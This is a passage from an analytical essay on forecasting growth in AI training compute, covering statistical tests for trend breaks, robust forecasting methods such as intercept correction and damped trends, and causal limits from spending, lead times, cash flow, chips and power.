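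This is good evidence that growth at the frontier slowed at some point, but weaker evidence that the break helps with prediction. Epoch also cross-validated each shape, fitting it to nine tenths of the models and measuring the squared error on the rest. The average error was 0.53 for the simple trend and 0.51 for the kinked one. Cross-validation is also easier than forecasting if, as is usual, the models left out come from all years, because the fit then mostly fills gaps in the past.

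Epoch found no robust break in the wider set of notable models. The simple trend had the lowest BIC (1,351.9, against 1,358.1 for the kinked one), although the kinked trend won in 42% of the bootstrap samples. The interval for its break date ran from November 2013 to October 2023, nearly the whole record, and the interval for growth after the break ran from 3.9x to more than 100,000x a year. The upper end is so high probably because, in some samples, the best break fell so late that the last segment covered only a few months, and a chance run of large models looked like explosive growth even though each segment had to contain at least ten models.

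### How outliers change the new growth rate

Including AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero lowers the growth rate after the kink from 4.2x to 3.3x a year. Both used far more compute than other models of their time, mostly to simulate games. The two lines in a kinked trend must meet, so two very high points near the break raise the meeting point and make the later line rise more slowly. Epoch left out both models because they are unusual examples of machine learning.

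That choice is reasonable, but the 3.3x figure depends on the shape of the fitted trend as well as on the outliers. With the AlphaGo systems included, the discontinuous trend has the lowest BIC and gives 4.4x. The outliers affect its later growth rate less because it can drop to a lower level after the break. The table's four growth rates from fits with a break imply increases of 410-fold to 2,600-fold over five years.

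The choice of trend is similarly ambiguous for the ten largest language models, where Epoch found a break around mid-2020. The kinked and discontinuous trends have almost the same BIC (136.3 and 135.7), but growth after the break is 5.0x a year with the kinked trend and 6.7x with the discontinuous one. Epoch's headline figure uses the kinked trend. For Google DeepMind's models alone, the discontinuous trend's BIC was 34 points better than the simple trend's, but its cross-validation error was larger, so Epoch kept the simple trend.

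### Who counts as the frontier

Epoch's result barely changes with the number of models counted as frontier. For every cutoff from the five largest models to the twenty largest, the simple trend gives growth of 5.2x to 5.4x a year since 2010, and the discontinuous trend has a much lower BIC.

A different kind of definition changes the growth estimate much more. In its 2022 paper, Epoch counted a model as large-scale if its compute was well above the average for models from the same two-year period. Applied to the 2024 data, that rule gives growth of 3.7x a year since 2010 instead of 5.3x. In 2022, it gave only 2.3x a year for 2016 to 2022.

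A forecaster who followed the advice to use the latest trend could have adopted that 2.3x. Extending GPT-3's training compute at 2.3x a year to the release of GPT-4 gives about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, while GPT-4 is estimated to have used 2 × 10²⁵. The same method gives a figure about nine times too low for Gemini Ultra. The long-run rate of 4x a year gives figures within a factor of two for both models. So the slowdown was probably real, but the estimate of the new growth rate was poor, and a forecast using the older data would have been more accurate.

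### What a short series can reveal

Twenty quarters is little data for detecting even a large change. With noise of 0.2 a quarter and ten quarterly changes on each side of the break, a Chow test at a known date detects a fall in growth from 6x to 2.5x a year about 70% of the time. A search over dates detects it well under half the time, and would need about fifteen quarters on each side, or more than seven years of data, to succeed more often than not.

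Dating the break is harder still. Hansen presents a formula by Jushan Bai for the confidence interval. For a change in average growth it simplifies to

break date ± c × s² / δ²

where s is the noise per quarter, δ is the change in the log growth rate, and c is 7.7 for a 90% interval. With s = 0.2 and δ = 0.22, the interval is about six quarters either way, or three years in total. The number of observations does not appear in the formula. Waiting for more data helps the forecaster to confirm that a break happened and to estimate the new rate, but barely narrows down the date.

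These intervals may still be too narrow. Hansen dated the possible break in American economic growth to the end of 1980, and Bai's method gave a 90% interval from 1979 to 1982. Elliott and Müller argued that Bai's intervals are too short when breaks are small, and their method gave an interval from 1981 to 2011. Hansen thinks the wider intervals may be too wide, so it is not clear which are closer to the truth.

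*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) has the same limits with an AI series. It measures how much computing time AI models need, compared with human experts, to reach a given result in machine learning experiments. The models' efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months for the new doubling time. Jaffe and Sherburn located the break by running a Chow test at each date that left at least three models on either side. Holding the date fixed narrows the interval to 2.3 to 4.8 months, so not knowing the date accounts for a substantial part of the uncertainty.

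A related measure from the same experiments shows no break. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of the compute they used, doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The choice of measure matters for forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their new, faster trend into the AI Futures model, its median date for superhuman AI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, though they describe this substitution as naive.

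### Breaks near the end of the data

A forecaster most needs to know whether the rate has changed recently, but tests for a break are weakest at detecting recent changes. Hansen recommends searching only the middle 70% of a sample, because estimates near the edges are misleading. In a series of 20 quarters, this excludes the last three. Epoch's requirement of ten observations on each side of a break would exclude every date in the 18 quarters of chip sales.

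Ignoring these rules does not solve the problem. If growth fell from 6x to 2.5x a year two quarters ago, after 18 quarters at the old rate, F would typically be about 2.2, below the 3.79 threshold for a date chosen in advance. Growth would have to nearly stop for F to reach 8.68.

Contaldi was able to find a break less than a year before the end of the arXiv data because the monthly counts are accurate and their noise is small compared with the jump in submissions. Training compute data are much noisier, partly because most figures are outsiders' estimates. The most recent points have the most influence on the estimated new trend, and companies may later disclose information that changes them, as Anthropic did in December 2026.

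Economists have had trouble identifying changes in trend even with better data. *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth* examined whether growth in Canadian output per hour had slowed since 1990. The evidence was mixed, and the conclusions changed considerably from year to year as statisticians revised the data and added new observations. The study urged policymakers to use "extreme caution" with claims that the trend had changed.

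### Allowing for the next break

Even a forecaster who dates the break perfectly assumes, by using only the new trend, that the series will not break again during the forecast period, although it has just done so. Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2006) published a Bayesian method that allows for further breaks.

Their model uses the lengths of past regimes to estimate the probability that the current one ends in any given period. It also treats the parameters of each regime, such as its growth rate, as draws from one common distribution, and estimates the centre and spread of that distribution from the regimes so far. The forecast is an average over possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. In one, the current regime lasts until the forecast horizon. In the others, it ends after one period, two periods and so on, and the model draws new parameters from the common distribution.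 The model can also average over different numbers of past breaks when the data leave that number uncertain.

Suppose that, in the series that grew 6x and then 2.5x a year, a trend has a 5% chance of ending in any quarter. The current trend then has a 66% chance of lasting two more years and a 36% chance of lasting five. If new growth rates centre on the geometric mean of the two past rates, 3.9x a year, the central five-year forecast is an increase of about 230-fold, compared with 98-fold if the current trend continues. The forecast range is also wider, because the forecaster no longer treats the current rate as permanent.

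Pesaran and colleagues tested the method on the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills. Using monthly data from 1947 to 1997, they found six breaks and forecast the rate up to five years ahead. The typical error (root mean square) was 1.36 percentage points, compared with 2.06 for a model fitted to the full history without breaks and 2.00 for one fitted to a rolling five-year window. The result is encouraging, but it is little more than one trial because all the forecasts started from December 1997. The rate fell sharply after 2000, and the method did well largely because it allowed for such a change.

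According to the paper, forecasts from the latest regime alone should work well if that regime is long and a new break is unlikely. AI compute meets neither condition when the horizon is five years. But the Bayesian method relies on past regimes, and the Treasury bill data had seven. A compute series with one break has only two, which provide almost no evidence about how long regimes last or how much their growth rates differ.

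The model also assumes that future regimes will resemble past ones, which is doubtful for compute because the fastest growth came when the industry was small. In the example, the old 6x regime raises the forecast, although a shortage of chips, money or power would push growth below anything in the record. Pesaran and colleagues mention an extension in which the chance of a break depends on other variables, such as the likelihood of an oil price shock. For compute, a forecaster could use chip factory capacity or companies' spending plans for these variables.

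## The case for adapting quickly after a break

The economists David Hendry, Michael Clements and Jennifer Castle think forecasters usually lack evidence about the next break. They argue that forecasters will fail to foresee most breaks and should therefore choose methods that recover quickly after one. Such a method does not have to fit the past well or explain why the series changed.

### Why a change in the growth rate does the most damage

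*Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts* (Clements and Hendry, 2010) lists seven sources of forecast error, including inaccurate data, missing variables, imprecise estimates and chance. Many of these make forecasts less precise without pushing them in one direction, but a change in the average level or growth rate of a series makes one forecast after another wrong in the same direction.

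Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, show why with an equation. Applied to the growth of a series, and with a single outside influence, it reads:

g(t) = μ + β × [z(t) − κ] + n(t)

Here g(t) is log growth in quarter t, μ is its average and n(t) is a random shock. The influence z could be the interest rate. Its usual value is κ and its effect on growth is β.

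A forecaster who does not know that interest rates matter will leave them out. The forecasts will then be too high when rates are unusually high and too low when they are unusually low, but these errors cancel out over time because z averages κ. If the forecaster includes interest rates and β then changes, the forecasts become less precise but are still right on average. If μ falls from 0.45 to 0.23, however, forecasts that use the old μ will be too high by an average of 0.22 a quarter until the forecaster updates it. A lasting rise in interest rates would have a similar effect, because it lowers average growth.

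These errors add up over longer forecasts. After 20 quarters, an error of 0.22 a quarter comes to 4.4 on the logarithmic scale, so the forecast is about 80 times too high. Random shocks of 0.2 a quarter partly cancel, so over the same period they typically add up to 0.9, or a factor of 2.4.

Clements and Hendry add that the most harmful breaks are also the easiest to detect after the event. With compute data, however, a search over twenty quarters would usually miss even a fall in growth from 6x to 2.5x a year. The methods below don't require testing for a break first, so a forecaster can use them all the time.

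### Why the best-fitting model can go on failing

Many economic models assume that a series returns to a long-run path after a disturbance. For a growth rate, a simple version is:

forecast of g(t+1) = g(t) + λ × [μ − g(t)]

λ is the share of the gap between current and average growth that closes each quarter. If growth did return to 0.45 after every disturbance in the old regime, this model fits the old data better than one that ignores the tendency to return.

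Suppose that λ is 0.5 and growth settles at 0.23. The model forecasts 0.34 for the next quarter, halfway back to the old average, and then 0.40, 0.42 and 0.44. Together these imply 4.9x growth over the year, when the true figure is 2.5x. When the next quarter's growth is 0.23 again, the model repeats the same forecast. This happens even if the model described the series exactly before the break. Hendry (2005) noted that after such a shift the forecasts tend to move in the opposite direction to the data.

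The UK government's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), seems to have had this problem. Castle, Hendry and Martinez (2026), in *Improving Forecasting Accuracy at the OBR*, found that its forecasts of productivity, or output per hour worked, have been persistently too high since 2010, as if growth were about to return to its rate before the financial crisis. The OBR uses a large model with many linked equations. A shift can change several of them at once, and identifying and re-estimating those equations may take many quarters.

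### Methods that recover quickly

The simplest remedy is to forecast from the latest difference. If y is the logarithm of the series, the forecast for h quarters ahead is:

y(t) + h × [y(t) − y(t−1)]

This last-quarter rule assumes that the series will keep growing as fast as it did in the latest quarter. It works because that quarter's growth already reflects everything that has changed, including causes the forecaster knows nothing about. But that growth also includes the quarter's random shock. The error in a forecast for the next quarter therefore includes both the old shock and the new one, which makes its variance twice that of a forecast that uses the true growth rate.

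Intercept correction does something similar while keeping the forecaster's model. The forecaster adds the model's latest error to its next forecast:

corrected forecast of g(t+1) = model's forecast of g(t+1) + [g(t) − model's forecast of g(t)]

If the model is just a constant growth rate μ, this gives μ + g(t) − μ = g(t), which is the last-quarter rule. With a richer model, the corrected forecast still includes the other effects the model captures, such as that of interest rates.

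Clements and Hendry (1996) showed that such corrections can improve forecasts after a break. If the shift has size δ and the noise per quarter is s, the squared error for the next quarter averages 2s² with the correction and δ² + s² without it. The correction therefore helps only if δ is larger than s. If log growth falls from 0.45 to 0.23, δ is 0.22, barely above the noise of 0.2 assumed in the earlier examples.

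Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2011), in *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks*, got the same result in simulations. Intercept correction beat the other practical methods for the next few periods when the shift was four times the noise, but did worse than leaving the model alone when the shift was 0.8 times the noise. They also tested a case where the forecaster knew the break's exact date and shape and had to estimate only its size and speed. Even that knowledge improved the forecasts little compared with the simple corrections.

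Castle and colleagues tested the corrections on British data in a 2016 overview. The table gives typical errors (root mean square), in percentage points, for forecasts of annual GDP growth one quarter ahead in 2008–2011 and of the unemployment rate one year ahead in 2009–2014.

| Series and model | Model as fitted | Model with correction |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, from its own past | 1.6 | 1.0 |
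| GDP growth, with inflation and interest rates | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Unemployment, with interest rates and growth | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Unemployment, with return to a long-run path | 1.1 | 1.4 |

GDP growth fell sharply in 2008, and the corrections cut its forecast errors by about 40%. Unemployment had no comparable shift in its average, and the corrections raised its forecast errors by about a quarter. Castle and colleagues compare the methods to insurance, which people pay for even in years without a disaster. The test covers only 14 quarters and six years, and all the forecasts are one step ahead, so it provides no evidence about long horizons.

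A rolling window is a compromise between the last quarter and the full history. The forecaster estimates μ from the last m quarterly changes, as in the random walk with drift, and keeps m fixed as new data arrive, so that old quarters drop out. A short window recovers from a break sooner, and a long one averages out more noise. Since the best length depends on when the last break happened, which the forecaster does not know, another option is to calculate the estimate for several windows and average the results:

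estimated μ = [μ(m₁) + μ(m₂) + … + μ(m_w)] / w

where μ(m) is the estimate from a window of m quarters and w is the number of windows.

The damped trend takes a different approach and assumes that current growth will fade. Gardner and McKenzie (2010), in *Why the damped trend works*, write it as a form of exponential smoothing, which gives recent data more weight than older data. It keeps a running estimate of the level of the series, L, and of its growth per quarter, B:

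L(t) = a × y(t) + (1 − a) × [L(t−1) + φ × B(t−1)]

B(t) = c × [L(t) − L(t−1)] + (1 − c) × φ × B(t−1)

forecast for t+h = L(t) + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) × B(t)

The constants a, c and φ lie between 0 and 1. Higher values of a and c make the estimates follow the latest data more closely, and if all three constants equal 1, the method is the last-quarter rule. Gardner and McKenzie interpret φ as the probability that the current trend continues for another period, so a φ of 0.9 implies that trends last ten quarters on average.

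They fitted the method to the 3,003 series of the M3 forecasting competition. The best fit included damping in 84% or 70% of the series, depending on how they set the starting values. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019) studied a later competition with 100,000 series in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*. They also recommend damping, and they advise averaging several methods, including at least one that recovers quickly from breaks.

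Those results may not carry over to compute, because few of the economic and business series in such competitions are likely to grow severalfold a year. With B at 0.23 and φ at 0.9, the damped trend forecasts 6-fold growth over five years, while the undamped trend forecasts 98-fold. Ten or so quarters of noisy data are too few to show whether φ is 0.9 or 1. The equations also damp growth towards zero, whereas most of the reasons to expect a slowdown in compute imply slower growth rather than none. A forecaster could damp towards a lower positive rate instead, but would have to choose that rate.

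### A worked example

Suppose log growth has been 0.45 a quarter (6x a year) for ten quarters and then falls permanently to 0.23 (2.5x a year). The table shows each method's growth forecast for the coming year, ignoring noise for now. The correct forecast is 2.5x.

| Method | One quarter after the change | Two quarters after | Four quarters after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-sample average | 5.6x | 5.2x | 4.7x |
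| Four-quarter average | 4.9x | 3.9x | 2.5x |
| Last-quarter rule | 2.5x | 2.5x | 2.5x |
| Average of the three | 4.1x | 3.7x | 3.1x |

One quarter after the change, for example, the four-quarter average covers three quarters at 0.45 and one at 0.23. That gives 0.395 a quarter, or 1.58 over the year, which is growth by a factor of e^1.58, or 4.9. The full-sample average is still far too high after a year because ten of its fourteen quarters come from before the change. The bottom row averages the three growth estimates on the logarithmic scale.

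The last-quarter rule has no error here only because the example has no noise. With random shocks of 0.2 a quarter, the variance from the random walk formula adds to each method's squared bias. The next table gives the typical error as a factor, so 2 means that forecasts are typically twice or half the true value. Even a forecaster who knew the new growth rate exactly would typically be off by a factor of 1.49.

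| Method | One quarter after the change | Two quarters after | Four quarters after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-sample average | 2.53 | 2.38 | 2.17 |
| Four-quarter average | 2.39 | 2.05 | 1.76 |
| Last-quarter rule | 2.45 | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| Average of the three | 2.10 | 1.98 | 1.81 |

The last-quarter rule is now worse than the four-quarter average at every date, and from the second quarter on it is also worse than the full-sample average. One quarter after the change, it would beat the four-quarter average only if the noise were below about 0.19. Averaging the three estimates works best at first, because their errors partly offset one another, and after a year it is only slightly worse than the four-quarter average.

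### What a one-quarter blip does

One quarter after the change, the forecaster cannot tell from the sales figures whether the fall in growth will last. Suppose growth returns to 0.45 in the next quarter. The three forecasts are the same as before (5.6x, 4.9x and 2.5x), but the correct figure is now 6.0x. The full-sample average is almost right, while the last-quarter rule is too low by a factor of 2.4.

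The last-quarter rule does even worse if factories make up the lost output in the next quarter. Growth in that quarter is 0.67, so the rule forecasts 15x for the following year, up from 2.5x three months earlier. The four-quarter average now includes both the dip and the rebound, so it correctly forecasts 6.0x.

A data error can produce the same pattern. If Epoch AI underestimated one quarter's chip sales and got the next quarter right, the series would show a dip and a rebound that never happened. Castle, Clements and Hendry note that a break and a measurement error look identical after only one new observation but require opposite corrections. Statistical models that separate trend from shock have the same difficulty until more quarters of data are available.

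### What it would take to foresee a break

Recovering quickly would matter less if forecasters could see breaks coming. In their 2011 work, Castle and colleagues list six conditions for that:

1. The break is predictable, which means that its causes exist beforehand.
2. Information relevant to predicting it exists.
3. The forecaster has that information at the forecast origin.
4. The forecasting model uses it.
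5. The forecaster has a workable way to select the right model.
6. The forecasts are accurate enough to be useful, and so are the estimates of their uncertainty.

Their example is the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which was caused by an undersea earthquake off Sumatra. Later research showed that the stress in that region was measurable beforehand, but nobody had that information in time. Warning devices could still have helped once the wave had started, but the Indian Ocean, unlike the Pacific, had none, so the forecast failed on the third condition. Such devices are now in place, and forecasters can predict when and where a tsunami will arrive. The 2011 work offers no clear example of an economic break that anyone forecast in advance.

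A slowdown in compute that forecasters expect but cannot date meets some of these conditions. Its likely causes, such as limits on chip factories, power and money, already exist, and some of the relevant information is public, including OpenAI's plans for its data centres. The fourth condition fails for every formula in this section, because none has a term for factory capacity or budgets. A forecaster could add one, but estimating its effect normally requires at least one earlier break of the same kind, and the compute series may not contain a slowdown caused by a shortage of power or money.

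The missing date mainly affects the last condition. Suppose a forecaster is sure that growth will fall from 2.5x to 1.5x a year at some point in the next five years. The total increase is 7.6-fold if growth falls immediately and 98-fold if it falls at the very end. Each year of error in the date changes the forecast by a factor of 1.67. Knowing that a break will come still helps, because assuming a break halfway through gives 27-fold, a more sensible central forecast than 98-fold. But that knowledge is not enough for a decision that needs the answer to within a factor of two.

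Forecasts of human activity can also change the outcome. If companies believe a forecast that power will run short in 2028, they may build enough generators to prevent the shortage, and the forecast will look wrong even though it was useful.

### Committing to a five-year plan today

Someone who has to order a power plant or fund doctoral places this year cannot wait to see how the series develops. If growth changes after that decision, a method that recovers quickly will only show how wrong the plan was. Clements and Hendry acknowledge that the last-quarter rule fares no better than an ordinary model when the break comes after the forecast, and that it "closely tracks outcomes after the event".

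Adapting quickly can still improve a five-year forecast when the latest break has already happened. An error in the estimated current growth rate compounds over the forecast horizon, so correcting it helps most in long plans. In the worked example, a five-year forecast made a year after the change using the full-sample average would be 23 times too high.

The OBR evidence supports this. Castle, Hendry and Martinez compared the OBR's productivity forecasts with a simple method that averages over the previous two years. Before the pandemic, the simple method was clearly better from about five quarters ahead. With data through 2025, the two did about equally well up to ten quarters ahead, and the simple method was increasingly better beyond that. This covers only one series, in which growth fell and stayed low, and the economists were testing their own method. It is still relevant to the objection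 because the forecasts extended five years ahead.

For a plan that long, the forecaster should not use the fastest rule, which uses only the last quarter's growth. With noise of 0.2 a quarter, one standard deviation of its five-year error is a factor of 60, even if growth never changes again. With an eight-quarter window, it is a factor of 5.3.

Planners can also commit in stages. Suppose growth falls from 2.5x to 1.5x a year after the first year of a five-year plan. A planner who fixed all five years at the start will end with 7.7 times the capacity needed. If capacity takes two years to build and the planner updates the forecast every year, capacity peaks at 2.8 times what is needed, because orders placed after the second year use the new growth rate. The benefit of committing in stages shrinks as lead times lengthen.

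## The case for deriving the break from its causes: computing capacity

The statistical formulas leave out causes such as money, factories and electricity. A forecaster can also work out how fast each of these can grow and derive the growth of compute from them. With good information about the causes, this method could predict when the trend will break.

### Spending and computing power per dollar

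The simplest causal forecast uses an identity:

compute bought in a year = money spent × computing power per dollar

The yearly growth factor of compute purchases is the growth factor of spending times the growth factor of computing power per dollar. If spending doubles and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power as a year earlier, purchases of compute grow by a factor of 2.8. This relationship is true by definition, so it helps with forecasting only when there is a reason to expect one of the factors to change. Spending growth is more likely to change, because no budget can double every year for long.

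Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, applied this reasoning to the systems that train the largest models. GPT-4 was trained on about 24,000 Nvidia chips in 2022, the largest models of 2024 used about 100,000 chips of the next generation, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 of a newer kind in 2026. Because the newer chips are also faster, computing power per system rises about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55x a year. The cost per system rises from $4–5 billion in 2024 to $22–28 billion in 2026, or 2.35x a year. Computing power per dollar rises about 1.4x a year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate of the long-run trend.

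If costs kept rising at that pace, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considers borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030. The 2030 figure is more than the $720–740 billion that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together plan to invest across all their businesses in 2026 (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Nesov therefore expects spending on single systems to stop growing by about 2029, unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Compute would then grow only as fast as hardware improves, 1.4x a year, and its doubling time would lengthen from under seven months to about two years. Compute per training system could grow 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

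The 1.4x figure is uncertain because the two factors in the identity affect each other. If spending stopped growing, Nvidia would probably have to accept lower profit margins, and a dollar would buy more. Nesov replied that removing the margins would cut the cost of a system by at most 60%, which would save about three of the 22 years. In the other direction, chip companies fund better hardware from their sales, so hardware might improve more slowly if sales stopped growing.

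A commenter under Nesov's post estimated growth from the supply side by multiplying growth in chip production (1.3x a year) by growth in computing power per unit of chip area (1.2x), which gives 1.56x a year. Over ten years, compute would grow 85-fold at that rate and 29-fold at 1.4x. Both rates are far below the recent trend, so either would mean a large slowdown.

The same identity can give a forecast for the whole industry. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives the largest cloud companies' capital expenditure (spending on data centres, chips and other long-lived equipment) and analysts' average forecasts of it up to 2030. The last column multiplies the growth in spending by 1.4.

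| Year | Spending ($ billion) | Growth in spending | Implied growth in compute bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 416 | 1.7x | 2.4x |
| 2026 | 777 | 1.9x | 2.6x |
| 2027 | 1,100 | 1.4x | 2.0x |
| 2028 | 1,200 | 1.1x | 1.5x |
| 2029 | 1,100 | 0.9x | 1.3x |
| 2030 | 1,200 | 1.1x | 1.5x |

The results for 2025 and 2026 are close to the 2.5x a year that Epoch AI measured in chip sales, even though some of this money pays for buildings and warehouses. The table implies that yearly purchases will grow 6-fold from 2026 to 2030, whereas growth of 2.5x a year would multiply them by 39.

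However, analysts have been much too cautious about spending. Their average forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion by July (The Next Web, 2026). If their 2030 forecast is too low by the same proportion, purchases will grow about 9-fold. The error could be far larger over four years than over half a year, so the flat line after 2027 may partly reflect analysts' reluctance to forecast further growth.

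### Making spending depend on expected returns

A better forecast of spending needs a theory of why investors spend. Epoch AI's GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) model provides one. In each period, the economy divides its output between consumption and investment, including investment in compute. More compute allows larger training runs, which let AI do a larger share of the tasks that people do for pay. Running the AI systems also takes compute, so investment both expands the range of tasks AI can do and adds capacity to do them. The model solves for the path of investment that makes people best off over time. On that path, the last dollar invested adds as much to future consumption, discounted for the wait, as it takes from consumption today.

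The model therefore predicts spending, whereas an extrapolation takes it as given. Lower expected returns reduce spending and slow the growth of compute, and higher expected returns do the opposite, so the model can predict a break in either direction.

The model implies that the best policy would be to invest $25 trillion in AI today, about 60 times what the largest cloud companies invested in 2025. Wages total tens of trillions of dollars a year worldwide, so a technology that could do most paid work would justify enormous investment if investors were confident of getting it.

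Two of Epoch AI's own staff, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho, call this figure dubious in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), mainly because investors are very unsure of the returns. The hardware for the second phase of Colossus, the data centre of the AI company xAI, cost nearly $10 billion. A system a thousand times larger would cost at least $10 trillion, and a mistake would be ruinous. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

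Edelman and Ho expect investors to increase spending about tenfold at a time and check the returns after each step. An investor who spends $100 billion and is disappointed has lost 1% of what the full expansion would have cost. GATE also largely leaves out the time each step takes, which is the basis of Edelman and Ho's own forecast.

### Longer lead times

The lead time of an AI project is the time between planning it and having a working product. Edelman and Ho estimate that lead time grows with the size of the investment, because larger projects need things that take longer to build.

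| What the project requires | Investment | Lead time in years | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 | Google Cloud takes reservations hours or days ahead |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 | Meta waited six months for 10,000 chips |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 | xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 | Meta expects to finish Hyperion in 2029 or 2030, after 4 to 5 years |
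| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 | Equipment takes 12 to 18 months to arrive |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 | TSMC's plant in Arizona takes about 3 years to build, without permits |

From the top of the table to the bottom, investment grows 10,000-fold and the lead time grows by four to five years, so each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year. Investors who wait for the results of one step before paying for the next will therefore take longer with each successive step.

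Edelman and Ho apply this rule to OpenAI, which in mid-2025 had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2x a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. With longer lead times, they expect it to reach that level around 2035.

The five-year difference depends on how the delays add up. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion, a 67-fold increase, lengthens the lead time by only 1.8 years. If the company received its final order 1.8 years late, it would reach a trillion dollars in about 2032. But suppose it expands by 2.2x at a time, that each expansion would take a year at today's lead time, and that it cannot begin one until the previous one is working. Each expansion then takes longer than the one before, and the delays add up to about four years, or nearly six if the lead time for each expansion depends on the size it reaches rather than the size it starts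 from. The forecast of 2035 therefore depends on both the lead-time rule and the assumption that investors will not overlap the steps.

Edelman and Ho give several reasons they could be wrong. Colossus took 122 days to build, when a project of its size would normally take about two years. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and a government determined to build could pay to shorten other delays. Investors might also be able to predict commercial returns from tests of AI systems, without waiting for a finished product. Edelman and Ho allow that the lead time might grow by as little as four months for each tenfold increase. That would cut the delay in the step-by-step calculation from about four years to about 16 months and move the trillion-dollar date to 2032.

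They are confident about the direction of the effect but much less confident about its size. They limit the claim to a company's total stock of compute, and think the company's training runs could keep growing 5x a year for another year or two.

### Late deliveries and slower growth

A long lead time does not by itself slow growth. If chips always arrive two years after customers order them, deliveries grow exactly as fast as orders grew two years earlier. Growth slows only while the lead time is getting longer. On the logarithmic scale,

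growth of deliveries = growth of orders × (1 − yearly increase in the lead time, in years)

If orders grow 2.5x a year and the lead time lengthens by three months a year, deliveries grow 2.0x a year (2.5 to the power 0.75). Once the lead time stops lengthening, deliveries grow 2.5x a year again, but from a lower level than if the lead time had stayed constant.

If opponents block a fifth of all planned data centres every year, capacity is a fifth lower than planned in each year but grows just as fast. If capacity grows 2.5x a year, this loss equals a delay of about three months. To slow the growth, opponents would have to block a share that rises each year.

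To forecast a lasting break, a forecaster has to find an obstacle that keeps getting worse or that limits the growth rate itself, such as a budget that can grow only so fast.

### Money

Money is the limit most likely to change the growth rate. Epoch AI compared investment by the cloud companies Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Oracle with their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before investment. From the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, investment grew about 70% a year and cash flow about 23%. If both trends continued, investment would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Starting the cash flow trend at a different date moves that estimate by up to a quarter in either direction.

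Investment exceeded cash flow at about that time. *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026), a Reuters analysis, found that the five companies invested $556.9 billion in the first nine months of the year and generated $542.9 billion in cash flow. Investment had not previously exceeded cash flow in the data, which begin in 2011. The companies cut share buybacks by 83%. Amazon invested $75.9 billion in the third quarter, generated $42.4 billion and borrowed $48.1 billion. Alphabet borrowed $29 billion and raised another $12.4 billion by selling shares.

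Spending need not slow after the crossover, because all five companies remain profitable and can borrow. But if both trends continued, lenders and shareholders would have to cover a shortfall of about $370 billion in 2027 and $1 trillion in 2028. If they refused and investment could grow only as fast as cash flow, the identity implies that compute would grow by 1.23 × 1.4, or about 1.7x a year, compared with 2.4x at the old pace of investment. Over five years, compute would grow 15-fold at the slower rate and 76-fold at the faster one.

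As of October 2026, there was no sign of a refusal. By Fitzgerald's count, the four largest companies invested more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

Whether investors keep paying depends on revenue from AI, as Nesov's condition implies, and the evidence on that revenue is mixed. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the world's capacity to run AI models was growing 3.4x a year, while the volume of text they process was growing about 10x. That suggests buyers will take whatever capacity is added, although Epoch AI calls its figures highly uncertain, and revenue may not grow as fast as volume. But *Hyperscaler-Aktien nach dem OpenAI-Schock* (2026), a German market report, cites the Wall Street Journal as reporting that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, barely higher than two months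 earlier and almost 20% below the company's target for the quarter.

### Chips, memory and power

Even with unlimited money, companies can buy only what suppliers make. Bao and Zhang (2026), on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, report Jensen Huang's estimate that Nvidia's supply meets about 70% of demand. Memory is especially scarce. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers' inflated expectations* (November 2026) reports that Micron, an American memory maker, had already sold more than 75% of its output for fiscal 2027 and would not predict when supply would catch up with demand. Coherent, which makes optical parts for data centres, had filled nearly all its capacity for 2027 and was taking reservations for 2028.

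In a shortage, some of the extra spending raises prices instead of buying more chips. Micron's quarterly revenue rose 379%, and no memory maker can increase its output nearly fivefold in a year, so much of that rise must have come from prices. Computing power per dollar in the identity then grows more slowly than 1.4x a year, so a forecaster who follows only spending will predict too much compute.

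A shortage of this kind slows growth until new factories open and then allows some catching up, so much of its effect is a delay. A longer-lasting change could come from the factories that make the processors. The commenter who estimated 1.56x a year noted that AI chips took only 5–10% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them. AI chip production could therefore grow faster than factory capacity by displacing other products, though no faster than suppliers could provide memory and packaging (the step that joins processors and memory into one unit). Once AI has taken the capacity available from other products, its chip production can grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories, and the commenter expected growth to slow from 1.65x a year to about 1.3x. Another commenter expected factory capacity to become a problem around 2028.

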